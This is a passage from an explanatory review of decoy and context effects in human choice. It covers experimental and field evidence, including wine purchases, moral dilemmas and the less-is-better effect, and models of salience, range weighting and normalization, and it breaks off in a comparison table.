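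Hasan and colleagues found that layout made no overall difference. This contradicts Cataldo and Cohen (2019), who found an attraction effect when the display helped people compare options one attribute at a time, but none when it encouraged them to judge each option as a whole. Hasan and colleagues suggest that participants in longer experiments may adopt shortcuts that are more sensitive to layout.

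The choice of product also mattered. Hasan and colleagues took the highlighters and paper towels from an older experiment with very large effects, in which the target received 80% and 82% of the choices between it and the competitor. Analyzed separately, those two products showed a significant effect in 20 of the 24 conditions. The apartments, cars and laptops, which were new, showed one in only 11, even though they supplied more data. Researchers who reuse materials that worked before will tend to overestimate the effect.

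The units of measurement are another possible explanation. The new products had two ratings on the same ten-point scale, so a participant could add an option's ratings, compare the total with the next option's, and largely ignore the decoy. *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice* (Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood, 2024) tested this in two experiments with 954 adults and found robust attraction and compromise effects when the two attributes had scales that people couldn't compare directly. Asking for prices instead of choices may also weaken the effects. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* addresses this difference and proposes a theory of when context will fail to reverse a preference.

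### Relative and absolute shares

A split of 60% to 40% leaves out the people who chose the decoy, but testing regularity requires the target's absolute share, meaning its share of all choices. Under regularity, the two targets' absolute shares can't add up to more than 100%, so they can't average more than 50%. In earlier experiments, decoys usually took 5% to 10% of choices. If they took 10% here, a target with 60% of the rest would have an absolute share of 54%, which violates regularity. For the weakest of the 24 conditions, the same calculation gives 49%, which is consistent with regularity.

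Studies of all three context effects show the same gap between the two measures. Cai and Pleskac combined 23 papers with 29,538 observations in a meta-analysis, *Where are the context effects?* They found that the attraction, compromise and similarity effects all reliably changed the relative share of one original option against the other. The attraction and compromise effects had only a weak influence on absolute share. Invented figures show how this can happen:

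| Options offered | A | B | Decoy for A | A's share of A and B combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 50% | 50% | not offered | 50% |
| Decoy added, strong effect | 57% | 38% | 5% | 60% |
| Decoy added, weak effect | 49% | 43% | 8% | 53% |

Both effects violate IIA, but only the strong one violates regularity. In the last row, A sells slightly less than before and gains only relative to B.

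Data can therefore satisfy regularity and still be hard to reconcile with fixed values. If values were fixed, the last row would require at least seven of every hundred buyers to rank the decoy above B and B above A. They would then be ranking the decoy above A, even though A dominates it. If buyers had instead picked the decoy out of carelessness, A and B should have lost about equally, because they started level. A change in how people compare A with B is a more natural explanation. The similarity effect doesn't require such a change, because relative shares can change while everyone's preferences stay the same, as in the example of the red and blue buses.

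For a seller, the weak effect on absolute share matters more than the theory, because a decoy that takes most of its buyers from the competitor adds little or nothing to the target's sales. Cai and Pleskac also point out that nearly all the studies used the same arrangement of attributes, and leading models of choice make very different predictions about other arrangements.

### Wine, flights and longer lists

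In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) looked for the attraction effect in 3.6 million wine purchases by 755,158 customers of a British grocery chain. They took prices from loyalty-card records and measured quality by the average star rating on Vivino, a wine-rating app. They had no record of what was on the shelves, so they inferred each choice set from the wines customers bought at the same store on the same day, and kept sets of 5 to 20 wines.

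Within these sets they followed 20 pairs of popular wines. One wine in each pair was cheaper and the other had a better rating, and overall the two sold about equally well. When neither wine dominated the average of the other wines in the set, sales split evenly. According to the model estimates, a wine's share of the pair's sales rose when it dominated that average, by about 2 percentage points for the cheaper wine and about 1 point for the better-rated one. The increase was larger when the wine dominated a larger proportion of the other wines. Devine and colleagues estimate that a shift of 1% to 2% toward the more expensive wines would have brought in about £19,000 over the three months, for the choice sets they analyzed.

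The effect appeared mostly in people who rarely bought wine. Frequent buyers were close to indifferent whichever wine dominated the set. Experience may make people less susceptible, because someone who knows the two wines doesn't need to compare them with whatever is next to them. Or, as Devine and colleagues also suggest, Vivino ratings may be a poor measure of what regular buyers think of a wine.

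This is evidence of a small shift in the predicted direction, but not of a violation of regularity, because the analysis covers only the relative sales of the two wines in each pair. The wines were also not assigned to stores at random. The analysis adjusted for the average price and rating of each set, but stores that stock different wines may also attract customers with different tastes. A wine can beat the average of the others without dominating any single bottle. The sales records also omit the purest decoys, which are wines so poor that nobody bought them.

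Randomized field experiments are rare, and their results conflict. A large one on a flight-comparison website (Rafai and colleagues, 2022, cited by Devine and colleagues) found no attraction effect among recommended flights. But on an online subscription service, sales rose after researchers encouraged randomly chosen creators to add a decoy plan.

Marini and Paglieri (2025), in *Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces*, found that the attraction effect survived when people had more options to choose from, and that two decoys worked better than one. Adding more than two undermined the effect, which is hard to reconcile with the steady increase in the wine data. Decoys also failed to help an option that was already a compromise between two others.

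### Moral choices

Researchers have reported decoy effects in choices of political candidates, public policies and job applicants. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) studied decisions in which helping one group means neglecting another, and gave each person the same choice twice, with a different decoy each time. In their first such test, a hurricane has hit a small town. Plan A has a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and plan B has a 30% chance of saving 33. The decoy is a third plan. In one version, it has a 40% chance of saving 22 people, so A dominates it. In the other, it has a 25% chance of saving 33, so B dominates it.

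Someone who chooses A in the first version and B in the second has followed the decoy both times, but may only have been inconsistent. As with Huber and colleagues' students, who also chose twice, the test is whether more people switch in the predicted direction than in the opposite one. Leaving aside anyone who picks a decoy, the gap between the two equals the decoys' effect on A's share:

(share who switch as predicted) − (share who switch the opposite way) = (A's share with its own decoy) − (A's share with B's decoy)

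This holds because people who choose A both times count equally in both of A's shares and cancel out. The difference on the left estimates the decoys' average influence, but it doesn't identify which people switched because of a decoy.

Fifty-one students each made ten pairs of these rescue decisions. They switched in the predicted direction in 11% to 14% of pairs, depending on the type of decoy. These rates mean little on their own. Hao and Lewis write that control decoys, which were worse than both plans, produced the fewest such switches, but their appendix gives a rate of 16%, higher than for any of the real decoys. The direction of the switches is stronger evidence. Of all switches, 84% went in the predicted direction when the decoy was worse than the target on one attribute, 76% when it was worse on both, and 33% with control decoys. For decoys worse on one attribute, the figures imply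 that students switched as predicted in about 12% of pairs and the other way in 2%, a net shift of roughly 10 percentage points. In a separate experiment with 150 students, gambles with the same numbers but dollars in place of lives gave a weaker result, with 66% of switches in the predicted direction for decoys worse on one attribute.

Hao and Lewis worried that students might treat the rescue plans as arithmetic, so they wrote further scenarios, most of which had at least one non-numerical attribute. In one, a sheriff has to release a prisoner from an overcrowded jail, and the prisoners differ in why they committed robbery and how likely they are to do it again. In another, a buyer weighs the price of a laptop against how the manufacturer treats its workers. One group of 475 people answered the two versions a day apart. The researchers then revised three of the scenarios, for example by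 widening the price differences, and another 456 people answered both versions in one session. For decoys worse than the target on one attribute, the table gives the share of switches that went in the predicted direction, so 50% means no effect.

| Scenario | Attributes | Two sessions | One session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency delivery of medicine | Speed, pollution | 68% | 89% |
| Unavoidable car accident | Severity of injury, its probability | 79% | 62% |
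| Rescue plan | Number of people, chance of success | 59% | 70% |
| Releasing a prisoner | Motive, risk of reoffending | 63% | 54% |
| Releasing a prisoner (revised) | Motive, age of victim | 54% | 61% |
| Buying a laptop (revised) | Price, treatment of workers | 43% | 93% |
| Buying boots (revised) | Price, treatment of workers | 24% | 82% |

The results for the boots changed from a strong tendency in the wrong direction to a strong one in the right direction when the gaps between prices grew. The effect therefore depended on the size of the price gaps, which has little to do with ethics. Hao and Lewis suspect that the original prices were so close that people based their choice only on how the workers were treated.

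The high percentages in the last column also make the effect look larger than it was, because few people switched. In the single-session experiment, with decoys worse on one attribute, 10% of pairs switched as predicted, 5% switched the opposite way and 78% didn't change, for a net shift of about 5 percentage points. In the two-session experiment, the net shift was 7 points with the same type of decoy, but zero with decoys worse on both attributes, where 23% of pairs switched in each direction. Memory may have reduced the effect in both experiments. In the two-session experiment, the shares for the whole group showed an attraction effect on the first day but not on the second.

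In scenarios without numbers, people may also disagree about which option is the decoy. Suppose the sheriff can release someone who robbed a child to help his own sick child, or someone who robbed a child to help his sick parent. Hao and Lewis made the second prisoner the decoy because most people in a pilot study thought a sick child was the better excuse. For someone who thinks a sick parent is the better excuse, the intended decoy dominates the target. When they simulated choices using the rankings of the 57 people in the pilot study, these disagreements reproduced part of the variation between scenarios. The attraction effect may therefore sometimes appear to fail because the experimenter misjudged people's values. Telling participants about dominance in advance made no difference.

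All these choices were hypothetical, but Hao and Lewis argue that policymakers may be open to the same influence because they also decide from written descriptions, at a distance from the people affected. Expertise in ethics doesn't seem to remove the effect, though it might still reduce it. Hao and Lewis cite Horvath and Wiegmann (2022), who found that additional options could reverse choices regardless of participants' expertise. The cases were based on the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley only by letting it kill another person.

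### Where the effects are dependable

The attraction effect is reliable under fairly narrow conditions. People must be choosing from a short list, weighing two quantities they can't simply add together, and have no strong prior preference. The decoy must be plainly worse than the target but not plainly worse than the competitor. Under these conditions, a decoy often shifts an even split between the original options to about 60–40 in the target's favor, which is enough to violate IIA and often regularity. In moral choices, the evidence points to a smaller net shift of between zero and about 10 percentage points, though this varies a good deal by scenario. In the wine data, the one large set of real purchases here, the shift is 1 or 2 points.

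The attraction effect is mostly absent when people taste the options, judge them from photographs or already know them well. Repulsion also occurs, but it has been harder to reproduce. It disappeared when Frederick and colleagues repeated the television study on a larger scale, and again when other researchers retested rectangles arranged in a triangle. The compromise effect reliably changes relative choice shares, but far fewer studies of displays and field settings have examined it. Measuring an effect with one product and display is therefore a poor way to predict its size, or even its direction, with another.

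## How the salient quality changes the ranking

People can reverse their ranking of two options without a third being added. This sometimes happens when they see the options one at a time, or when they are asked for a price instead of a choice. These reversals are easier to understand if we separate an attribute's importance to a person from its salience in a particular comparison. The importance of memory to a computer buyer might be 70 cents for each extra K. Its salience depends on the other computers in the shop, so a buyer who cares a great deal about memory may still neglect it when the difference in price is more striking.

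Researchers can't measure an attribute's importance just by asking people about it. Decision analysts often score each attribute from 0 for the worst available option to 1 for the best. On that scale, an attribute's weight should grow with its range. At 70 cents per K, going from the worst machine to the best is worth $224 if they differ by 320K and $448 if they differ by 640K. But *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which people's direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. People may have been rating how much they care about the attribute in general, and an analyst can't infer from that what they would give up for a particular amount of it.

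### Options judged alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors looking for a dictionary in a used book store. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and stated how much they would pay for each (joint evaluation). The rest saw only one (separate evaluation).

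Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Those who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the dictionary that looked new and $20 for the larger one. That $4 gap could be due to chance, but the change in ranking between joint and separate evaluation was highly significant.

The dictionaries involve a tradeoff, so a student could reasonably prefer either. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) removed the tradeoff. In one experiment, 69 students imagined buying ice cream on a beach in Chicago. One vendor underfilled a 10-ounce cup with 8 ounces, and the other overfilled a 5-ounce cup with 7 ounces. In another experiment, 104 students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups and eight saucers. Two of those cups and seven of the saucers were broken, so the larger set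 had seven more usable pieces than the smaller one.

| Option | Average price when judged alone | Average price when judged side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ounces of ice cream, cup underfilled | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 ounces of ice cream, cup overfilled | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| Dinnerware, 31 intact pieces and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| Dinnerware, 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |

Hsee used the term "less-is-better effect" for cases where people put a higher price on the smaller option. With the dinnerware, most of the reversal came from the larger set, whose price rose by almost $9 when people could also see the smaller one. With the ice cream, most of it came from the overfilled cup, whose price fell by 70 cents. The same pattern appeared when one cup was exactly full and the other overflowed, so the effect didn't depend on a partly empty cup.

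Vonasch and colleagues repeated the ice cream and dinnerware experiments in 2023 and again found the less-is-better effect in separate evaluation. Their results for joint evaluation were less consistent, and people who saw both sets of dinnerware showed no significant preference for the larger one. The evidence that people make this mistake when they see only one option is therefore stronger than the evidence that comparing options corrects it.

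Even "mistake" may be too strong a word. Hsee points out that nobody who saw only one set of dinnerware knowingly preferred less to more, because they could not have known the other set existed. They might also have taken the broken saucers as a sign that the set was old or poorly made. The ice cream valuations are harder to defend this way, because buyers could learn only the amount of ice cream from how full the cup was, and they had already been told the amount.

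Joint evaluation is better at showing which option is objectively superior, but separate evaluation may predict people's enjoyment more accurately, because they usually eat one ice cream or read one novel at a time. Hsee therefore doesn't conclude that joint evaluation is always the better method. A company testing two versions of a product has to decide whether it wants to know which is objectively superior or how much people will enjoy each one. Developers face the same choice when they ask people either to rate AI outputs one at a time or to rank them.

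### Attributes that mean little without a comparison

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate on their own. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows a torn cover is bad. When they see one dictionary, they rely mainly on its condition. When they see both, they can tell one has twice as many entries, and this difference starts to affect their valuations. An attribute's evaluability is how easily a person can tell whether a given value is good or bad without comparing it to another option.

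In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) tested this with a single attribute. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 to 10, based on her score in an invented exam. Each student saw only one score. All the students read that the exam was a good measure of potential and that higher scores were better, but they differed in what else they knew about the scores.

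| What students knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The lowest is 1,100 and the highest 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

When students had no further information, an extra 300 points added less than one point to their rating, and the differences could have been due to chance. Students who knew the average divided the scores into good and bad but hardly distinguished between scores within each group. Those who knew the lowest and highest scores gave every score a significantly different rating. The exam was equally relevant to all of them, so the importance of the score can't explain why it affected some ratings so much more than others.

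The same theory predicts when joint and separate evaluation will produce different rankings. In one of Hsee's studies, students set a salary for a programmer who would work in an unfamiliar language called KY. One candidate had written 70 programs in KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. The students offered more to the candidate with better grades when the candidates were judged separately ($32,700 against $26,800), but slightly more to the candidate with more experience when they were judged together ($33,200 against $31,200). The students also reported having a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than what the number of programs meant.

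In the most convincing test, the reversal disappeared. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment with two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had sound distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had distortion of 0.01%. Few people know whether 0.01% is a lot. Students who saw one machine offered $212 for the one with better sound and $256 for the one with more room, while students who saw both offered $228 and $204. Other students were told that distortion in most machines ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. They offered more for the machine with better sound whether they saw one machine ($222 against $177) or both ($222 against $186). The machines and the question were the same throughout, so the information about distortion must have removed the reversal.

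### Fairness and moral dilemmas

Similar reversals occur when people weigh their own interests against fairness. Hsee and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, in which participants imagined settling a dispute with a neighbor. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbor $800, and another gave each side $500. When participants compared the two directly, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they judged the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher.

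Evaluability may explain this. It's hard to say whether $600 is a good result without knowing what else was possible, but easy to see that the neighbor got more. In another study, participants who compared two candidates voted for the one who would create 5,000 jobs but had a criminal conviction over the one who would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. Participants who judged the candidates separately rated the one with the clean record higher.

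In 2018, Barak-Corren and colleagues applied joint evaluation to the trolley problem. Most people who consider the cases separately approve of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but disapprove of pushing someone in front of it to save the five. People who considered both cases together judged them more consistently. This doesn't establish that joint evaluation improves moral judgment, because a person can become consistent by approving of both actions or by rejecting both.

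### Choosing, pricing and matching

These experiments all varied how many options people saw at once, which Hsee and colleagues call the evaluation mode. Earlier researchers varied the question people answered, or the evaluation scale. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) studied pairs of bets in which one offered a large chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize (with invented figures, a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90). People choosing between such bets tend to take the likely win, but when they state the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they tend to ask more for the long shot.

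Psychologists usually explain this with the compatibility principle, which is that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so a person setting one focuses more on the $90 than on the 10%.

Reversals also occur between choosing and matching, a task in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. Suppose a buyer sees a 640K computer at $1,000 and a 960K computer with no price, and decides that the two would be equally attractive if the 960K computer cost $1,150. The extra memory is then worth $150 to this buyer, so they should choose the 640K computer if the other costs $1,200. But if they consider memory more important than price, they may well choose the one with more memory. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) proposed that the more important attribute has more influence in choice than in matching, which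 they called the prominence principle. A person can choose by picking the option that is better on the most important attribute, but to match two options they have to work out how much of one attribute would make up for a difference in the other.

Some reversals that researchers attribute to the question may come from the evaluation mode, because people see both bets when they choose but may price them one at a time. Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, varied the mode and the question independently. Whether they were choosing or pricing, participants favored the long shots when they evaluated the bets separately and the safer bets when they evaluated them jointly, so the mode mattered more than the question in this study.

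The prominence and compatibility principles can't explain Hsee's results, because his participants always answered the same question, and the larger ice cream and the larger set of dinnerware had no real disadvantage to weigh against their size.

### Salience theory and the two wines

Evaluability concerns what people miss when they can't compare. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, proposed a theory of what they notice when they can. An attribute of a product is salient if it is far from the average for the choice set, relative to its size. One formula they give for the salience of an attribute with value a is

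salience = |a − mean| / (a + mean)

where the mean is the average value of that attribute across the choice set. For each product, the buyer gives extra weight to whichever attribute has the higher salience.

The main example is a choice between a French wine and an Australian one. Suppose the French wine has a quality of 30 and the Australian wine 20, measured in dollars so that we can subtract the price. A shop sells them for $20 and $10. A restaurant charges $40 more for each, so they cost $60 and $50. The average quality is 25 in both places, but the average price is $15 in the shop and $55 in the restaurant.

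| Wine | Salience of quality | Salience of price in the shop | Salience of price in the restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 5/55 = 0.09 | 5/35 = 0.14 | 5/115 = 0.04 |
| Australian | 5/45 = 0.11 | 5/25 = 0.20 | 5/105 = 0.05 |

Price is therefore the salient attribute of both wines in the shop, and quality is the salient attribute of both in the restaurant. Suppose the less salient attribute counts half. In the shop, the French wine is worth 15 − 20 = −5 and the Australian wine 10 − 10 = 0, so the buyer takes the Australian one. In the restaurant, the French wine is worth 30 − 30 = 0 and the Australian wine 20 − 25 = −5, so the same person orders the French one. Without salience the two wines would tie in both places, at 10 each in the shop and −30 each in the restaurant. (The negative figures mean that a diner with fixed values would order neither. The example leaves out that possibility,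 as the basic theory does, and assumes the diner has decided to have wine.)

The French wine costs $10 more in both places. The restaurant's markup changes the ranking because a $10 difference is less noticeable between $50 and $60 than between $10 and $20. Bordalo and colleagues call this diminishing sensitivity. They show that when two products would otherwise tie, salience favors the one with more quality per dollar. That is the Australian wine in the shop, with 2 units of quality per dollar against 1.5, and the French wine in the restaurant, with 0.5 against 0.4.

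This version of the theory makes the wrong prediction about gasoline. If the price of every grade rises by the same amount, price should become less salient and drivers should switch to better grades. Bordalo and colleagues cite evidence from Hastings and Shapiro (2013) that many drivers switch to cheaper grades instead, and that their loss of income can't easily explain how many do. They therefore extend the theory so that the average also includes the prices a buyer expected. In the extended theory, a markup that people expect, as in a restaurant, makes them less sensitive to price, but a surprising increase makes them more sensitive. This covers both cases but makes the theory harder to test, because researchers seldom know what buyers expected. Bordalo and colleagues derive some predictions that can be tested without knowing this.

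One of the theory's predictions about decoys also looks doubtful. The theory implies that a decoy offering poor value for money helps high-quality options but not low-quality ones, but in Simonson's experiment a decoy helped the cheaper, lower-quality beer too.

### What a wider range does

Two other theories base the weight of an attribute on its range, meaning the difference between the best and worst values in the choice set. Both have the same form:

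value of an option = sum over attributes of w(range of the attribute) × (the option's utility on that attribute)

*A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (Kőszegi and Szeidl, 2011) assumes that people pay more attention to attributes on which their options differ more, so the weight w on an attribute rises with its range. *A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2019) assumes instead that a given difference looks smaller beside a larger one, so w falls as the range widens. It also assumes that w × range still rises, so a larger gap between the worst and best values always counts for more.

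Neither theory predicts that the buyer will switch wines in the restaurant, because the ranges of quality and price are 10 in both places. The theories make different predictions if we add a third wine to the shop, with a quality of 30 and a price of $30. The range of quality is still 10, but the range of price grows from 10 to 20. Suppose an attribute with a range of 10 has a weight of 1. Under relative thinking, the weight of price might fall to 0.7. The French wine's extra quality is still worth 10, but its extra cost counts as only 7, so the buyer chooses the French wine. Under focusing, the weight of price might rise to 1.4. The extra cost then counts as 14, so the buyer chooses the Australian wine.

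The new wine is a decoy for the French one, so relative thinking predicts the attraction effect, while focusing predicts the opposite. Salience theory also favors the French wine here, because its $20 price is now exactly average and no longer stands out.

Focusing is more plausible when there are many attributes. Suppose Los Angeles beats Chicago by 6 points on weather, and Chicago beats Los Angeles by 2 points on each of four other attributes. Chicago is better overall, 8 points to 6. If each attribute's weight equals its range, as focusing allows, Los Angeles's advantage in weather counts as 36 and Chicago's four advantages together count as 16, so people choose Los Angeles. Kőszegi and Szeidl conclude that people are too inclined to choose options whose advantages are concentrated in a few attributes. Relative thinking gives weather less weight than the other attributes because its range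 is larger, which makes Chicago look even better.

### Experiments on focusing and relative thinking

In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) derived predictions on which the two theories differ and tested them in a laboratory. He varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Price increases that widened the range of prices led people to buy more, as relative thinking predicts. He estimated that adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17% more.

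Changing one option usually changes the average as well as the range, so a result like this may not be due to the range. Bushong and colleagues kept the averages constant in their experiments. In one, 492 people imagined buying a phone for $500 after 30 minutes in a store, and then decided whether to spend another 15 minutes on a survey to save $5. Some had expected to pay between $490 and $510 and to spend between 5 and 55 minutes in the store. Others had expected to pay between $190 and $810 and to spend between 15 and 45 minutes. Among those who had expected a narrow range of prices, 58% chose the survey, compared with 44% of those who had expected a wide one.

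In another of their experiments, 570 participants ranked four real offers of pay for tedious counting tasks, and could receive one of the offers they ranked. Everyone's list included $2.20 for 14 tasks and $2.80 for 18 tasks. For some people, the other offers were $4.50 for 14 tasks and $0.50 for 18, which made the range of pay wide. For others, they were $2.80 for 2 tasks and $2.20 for 30, which made the range of effort wide. Relative thinking predicts that a wide range of pay will make the extra 60 cents look small, so more people will prefer the offer with less work, while focusing predicts that fewer will. The results supported relative thinking, with 64.5% preferring less work when the range of pay was wide and 53.7% when the range of effort was wide.

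In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) repeated this design with about 400 people in each condition, slightly different offers and simpler tasks. They then made the offers more complicated by adding two other kinds of work (translating numbers into letters and waiting at a screen). The table shows the share of people in each experiment who preferred the offer with lower pay and fewer counting tasks. A higher share in the last column supports relative thinking, and a higher share in the middle column supports focusing.

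| Experiment | Wide range of effort | Wide range of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bushong and colleagues, two attributes | 53.7% | 64.5% |
| Bondi and colleagues, two attributes | 48.1% | 47.3% |
| The same, with time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Bondi and colleagues, four attributes | 43.4% | 30.5% |

With two attributes and no time pressure, the range made no difference. Four attributes produced a clear focusing effect of 13 percentage points, and the difference between two and four attributes was also significant. The effect of time pressure is less certain. Participants who could earn a £0.50 bonus by finishing within 30 seconds showed a focusing effect of about 10 percentage points, but the difference from the version without a bonus was not significant at the usual 5% level. The difference between Bondi and colleagues' first result and the earlier finding of relative thinking was not significant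 at that level either, so the two may conflict less than they appear to.

Time pressure produced focusing rather than relative thinking, so haste probably doesn't explain the relative thinking in the earlier experiment. Bondi and colleagues considered that explanation because the earlier participants took a median of 19 seconds to rank the offers, compared with 35 in the new experiment.

Other evidence links focusing to complicated or hurried decisions. Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström (2021), in *Differences Attract*, studied choices between series of payments on different dates, treating each date as an attribute. Adding options that nobody chose but that widened the range of payments on one date made people more likely to choose the option that paid more on that date. The effect shrank when people saw the payments as numbers instead of graphs, or had to wait before answering.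 In a 2022 experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues, described by Bondi and colleagues, people agreed to too much overtime when the work was spread over several days and the bonus came all at once. Their willingness to work was 22.4% higher than ordinary discounting of future payments could explain.

Bushong and colleagues suggest that focusing and relative thinking may both occur, at different stages. When a decision has many attributes, people attend mainly to those with the widest ranges, as in focusing. Within the attributes they attend to, a given difference looks smaller when the range is wide, as in relative thinking. Bondi and colleagues model this by multiplying two weights, one that rises with the range and one that falls. A wider range then makes a given difference count for more or less, depending on which weight changes more. This model fits most of the results above, but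 it could fit almost any result unless researchers specify in advance when each weight will dominate. The number of attributes is so far the best-supported candidate for predicting this.

Ranges can't be the whole explanation, though. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization via a Double Decoy Effect*, added a second decoy whose attributes lay within the existing ranges. Any theory that bases weights only on ranges predicts that this won't change the relative shares of the target and the competitor, but the target's relative share fell significantly.

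## How the mind may compute value relative to the alternatives

Focusing, relative thinking and salience theory predict which attributes will count for more, but they explain less about how the brain arrives at those weights or what it stores after the choice. Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed several mechanisms, which differ on whether people hold a value for each option that context only distorts, or store only the results of comparisons. This matters for learning preferences from choices, because an observer who understands the distortion may be able to remove it, but if people store only comparisons, there may be no such value to recover.

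One example is enough to compare most of the mechanisms. Laptop A scores 6 for battery life and 2 for speed, and laptop B scores 2 for battery life and 6 for speed, so a buyer who adds the scores likes them equally. The shop may also stock a decoy, D, which scores 6 for battery life and 1 for speed, so A dominates it but B does not. Or it may stock C, which scores 7 and 1 and makes A the middle option.

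### Adding up advantages and disadvantages

The 1993 model by Tversky and Simonson gives each option a basic value and then adds a term for how well it compares with the others:

value of x = weighted sum of x's attributes + θ × (sum of x's relative advantages over the other options)

The weights in the first part can depend on options the person met earlier, such as computers with expensive memory. The number θ sets how much the present alternatives matter, and if it is zero they have no influence. The relative advantage of x over y is

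(advantages of x) / (advantages of x + disadvantages of x)

where a disadvantage counts for more than an equal advantage. The ratio is 1 when x dominates y and 0 when y dominates x.

Suppose both attributes have a weight of 1, θ is 1, and a disadvantage of t points counts as t². When the shop stocks only A and B, each laptop is 4 points ahead on one attribute and 4 behind on the other, so each has a ratio of 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 and a total of 8.2. Adding the decoy gives A an extra point, because A has no disadvantage against it. B is 5 points faster than the decoy but 4 points worse on battery life, so it gains only 5/(5 + 16) = 0.24. A's total is now 9.20 and B's is 8.44, so the decoy has produced an attraction effect.

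If the shop adds C instead, A is 1 point ahead of C and 1 behind, for a ratio of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. B is 5 ahead and 5 behind, for a ratio of 5/(5 + 25) = 0.17. A now leads B by 8.70 to 8.37, which is a compromise effect. The effect depends on large disadvantages counting disproportionately. If every disadvantage counted double, the ratio would be one third for every pair of these laptops, and the middle laptop would gain nothing.

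The weighted sum in the model is an underlying value that the present choice set doesn't affect. But the weights may depend on what the person has seen before, so this value may change over time.

### Dividing by the total or by the range

Neuroscientists start from a physical limit. A neuron can't fire less than zero times a second or more than a few hundred, so the brain has to fit whatever it is evaluating into that interval. They call this adjustment normalization. Divisive normalization divides each option's value v by the sum for the whole set:

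u(x) = v(x) / (sum of v(y) over all the options)

Range normalization uses only the highest and lowest values:

u(x) = (v(x) − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The first formula looks like Luce's rule, but u is a subjective value, not a probability. The person then chooses the option with the highest u, but sometimes errs because neural signals are noisy.

Divisive normalization can't produce an attraction effect if it operates on whole options. For an attraction effect, the decoy has to help the option it resembles more than it helps the other. But all the options have the same denominator, so adding one can't change the order of the others or the ratio between any two of them. The two original laptops are worth 8 each and the decoy 7, so adding the decoy takes both originals from 8/16 to 8/23, and they remain tied. Only the decoy's total value matters, so one scoring 1 and 6 would have the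 same effect as one scoring 6 and 1.

A third option can still make choices less accurate. If two options are worth 50 and 45, the difference between them after division by the sum is 0.044 when a third option is worth 18, and 0.037 when it is worth 40. Noise is more likely to obscure a smaller difference, so a better third option should lead to more mistakes. Under range normalization, the difference instead rises from 0.16 to 0.50, so a better third option should lead to fewer mistakes. Like division by the sum, range normalization can't produce an attraction effect when applied to each option's overall value, because it rescales all the options in the same way.

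*A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* (Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, 2012) solved this problem by applying range normalization to each attribute separately. The decoy laptop widens the range of speed from 4 points to 5 but leaves the range of battery life at 4. B's lead in speed now covers only four fifths of the range, while A's lead in battery life still covers all of it. With equal weights, A scores 1 for battery life and 0.2 for speed, a total of 1.2, while B scores 0 and 1, a total of 1. The model follows the same logic as relative thinking and also proposes a neural cause.

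Soltani and colleagues tested their model with gambles. For each participant, they first found a risky gamble as attractive as a 70% chance of $20. Participants then studied these two gambles and a third, the decoy, for eight seconds. One of the three disappeared, and participants had two seconds to choose between the others. When the decoy disappeared, participants tended to choose whichever original gamble dominated it. Decoys far from the original gambles strongly affected choices, but close ones had no significant effect. Range normalization predicts this pattern, whereas Soltani and colleagues found that the 1993 model predicts stronger effects from close decoys. However, Huber and colleagues had found that a much worse decoy worked no better than a slightly worse one, so the evidence on distance is mixed.

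Soltani and colleagues also object that the 1993 model requires too much computation, because it compares every pair of options. The number of pairs grows from 3 with three options to 45 with ten. Range normalization needs only the best and worst values of each attribute. Complete normalization discards the original amounts, though, so no absolute value remains. Soltani and colleagues also allow for partial normalization, in which the scale moves only part of the way toward the new range.

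Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, kept division but applied it to one attribute and one pair of options at a time:

value of x = sum over attributes, and over each other option y, of (x's score) / (x's score + y's score)

Against the decoy, A scores 6/12 for battery life and 2/3 for speed, a total of 1.17. B scores 2/8 and 6/7, a total of 1.11. The table gives A's value and then B's under each rule. The units differ between rules, so values can only be compared within a cell.

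| Rule | A and B only | Decoy D added | Extreme option C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages and disadvantages | 8.20, 8.20 | 9.20, 8.44 | 8.70, 8.37 |
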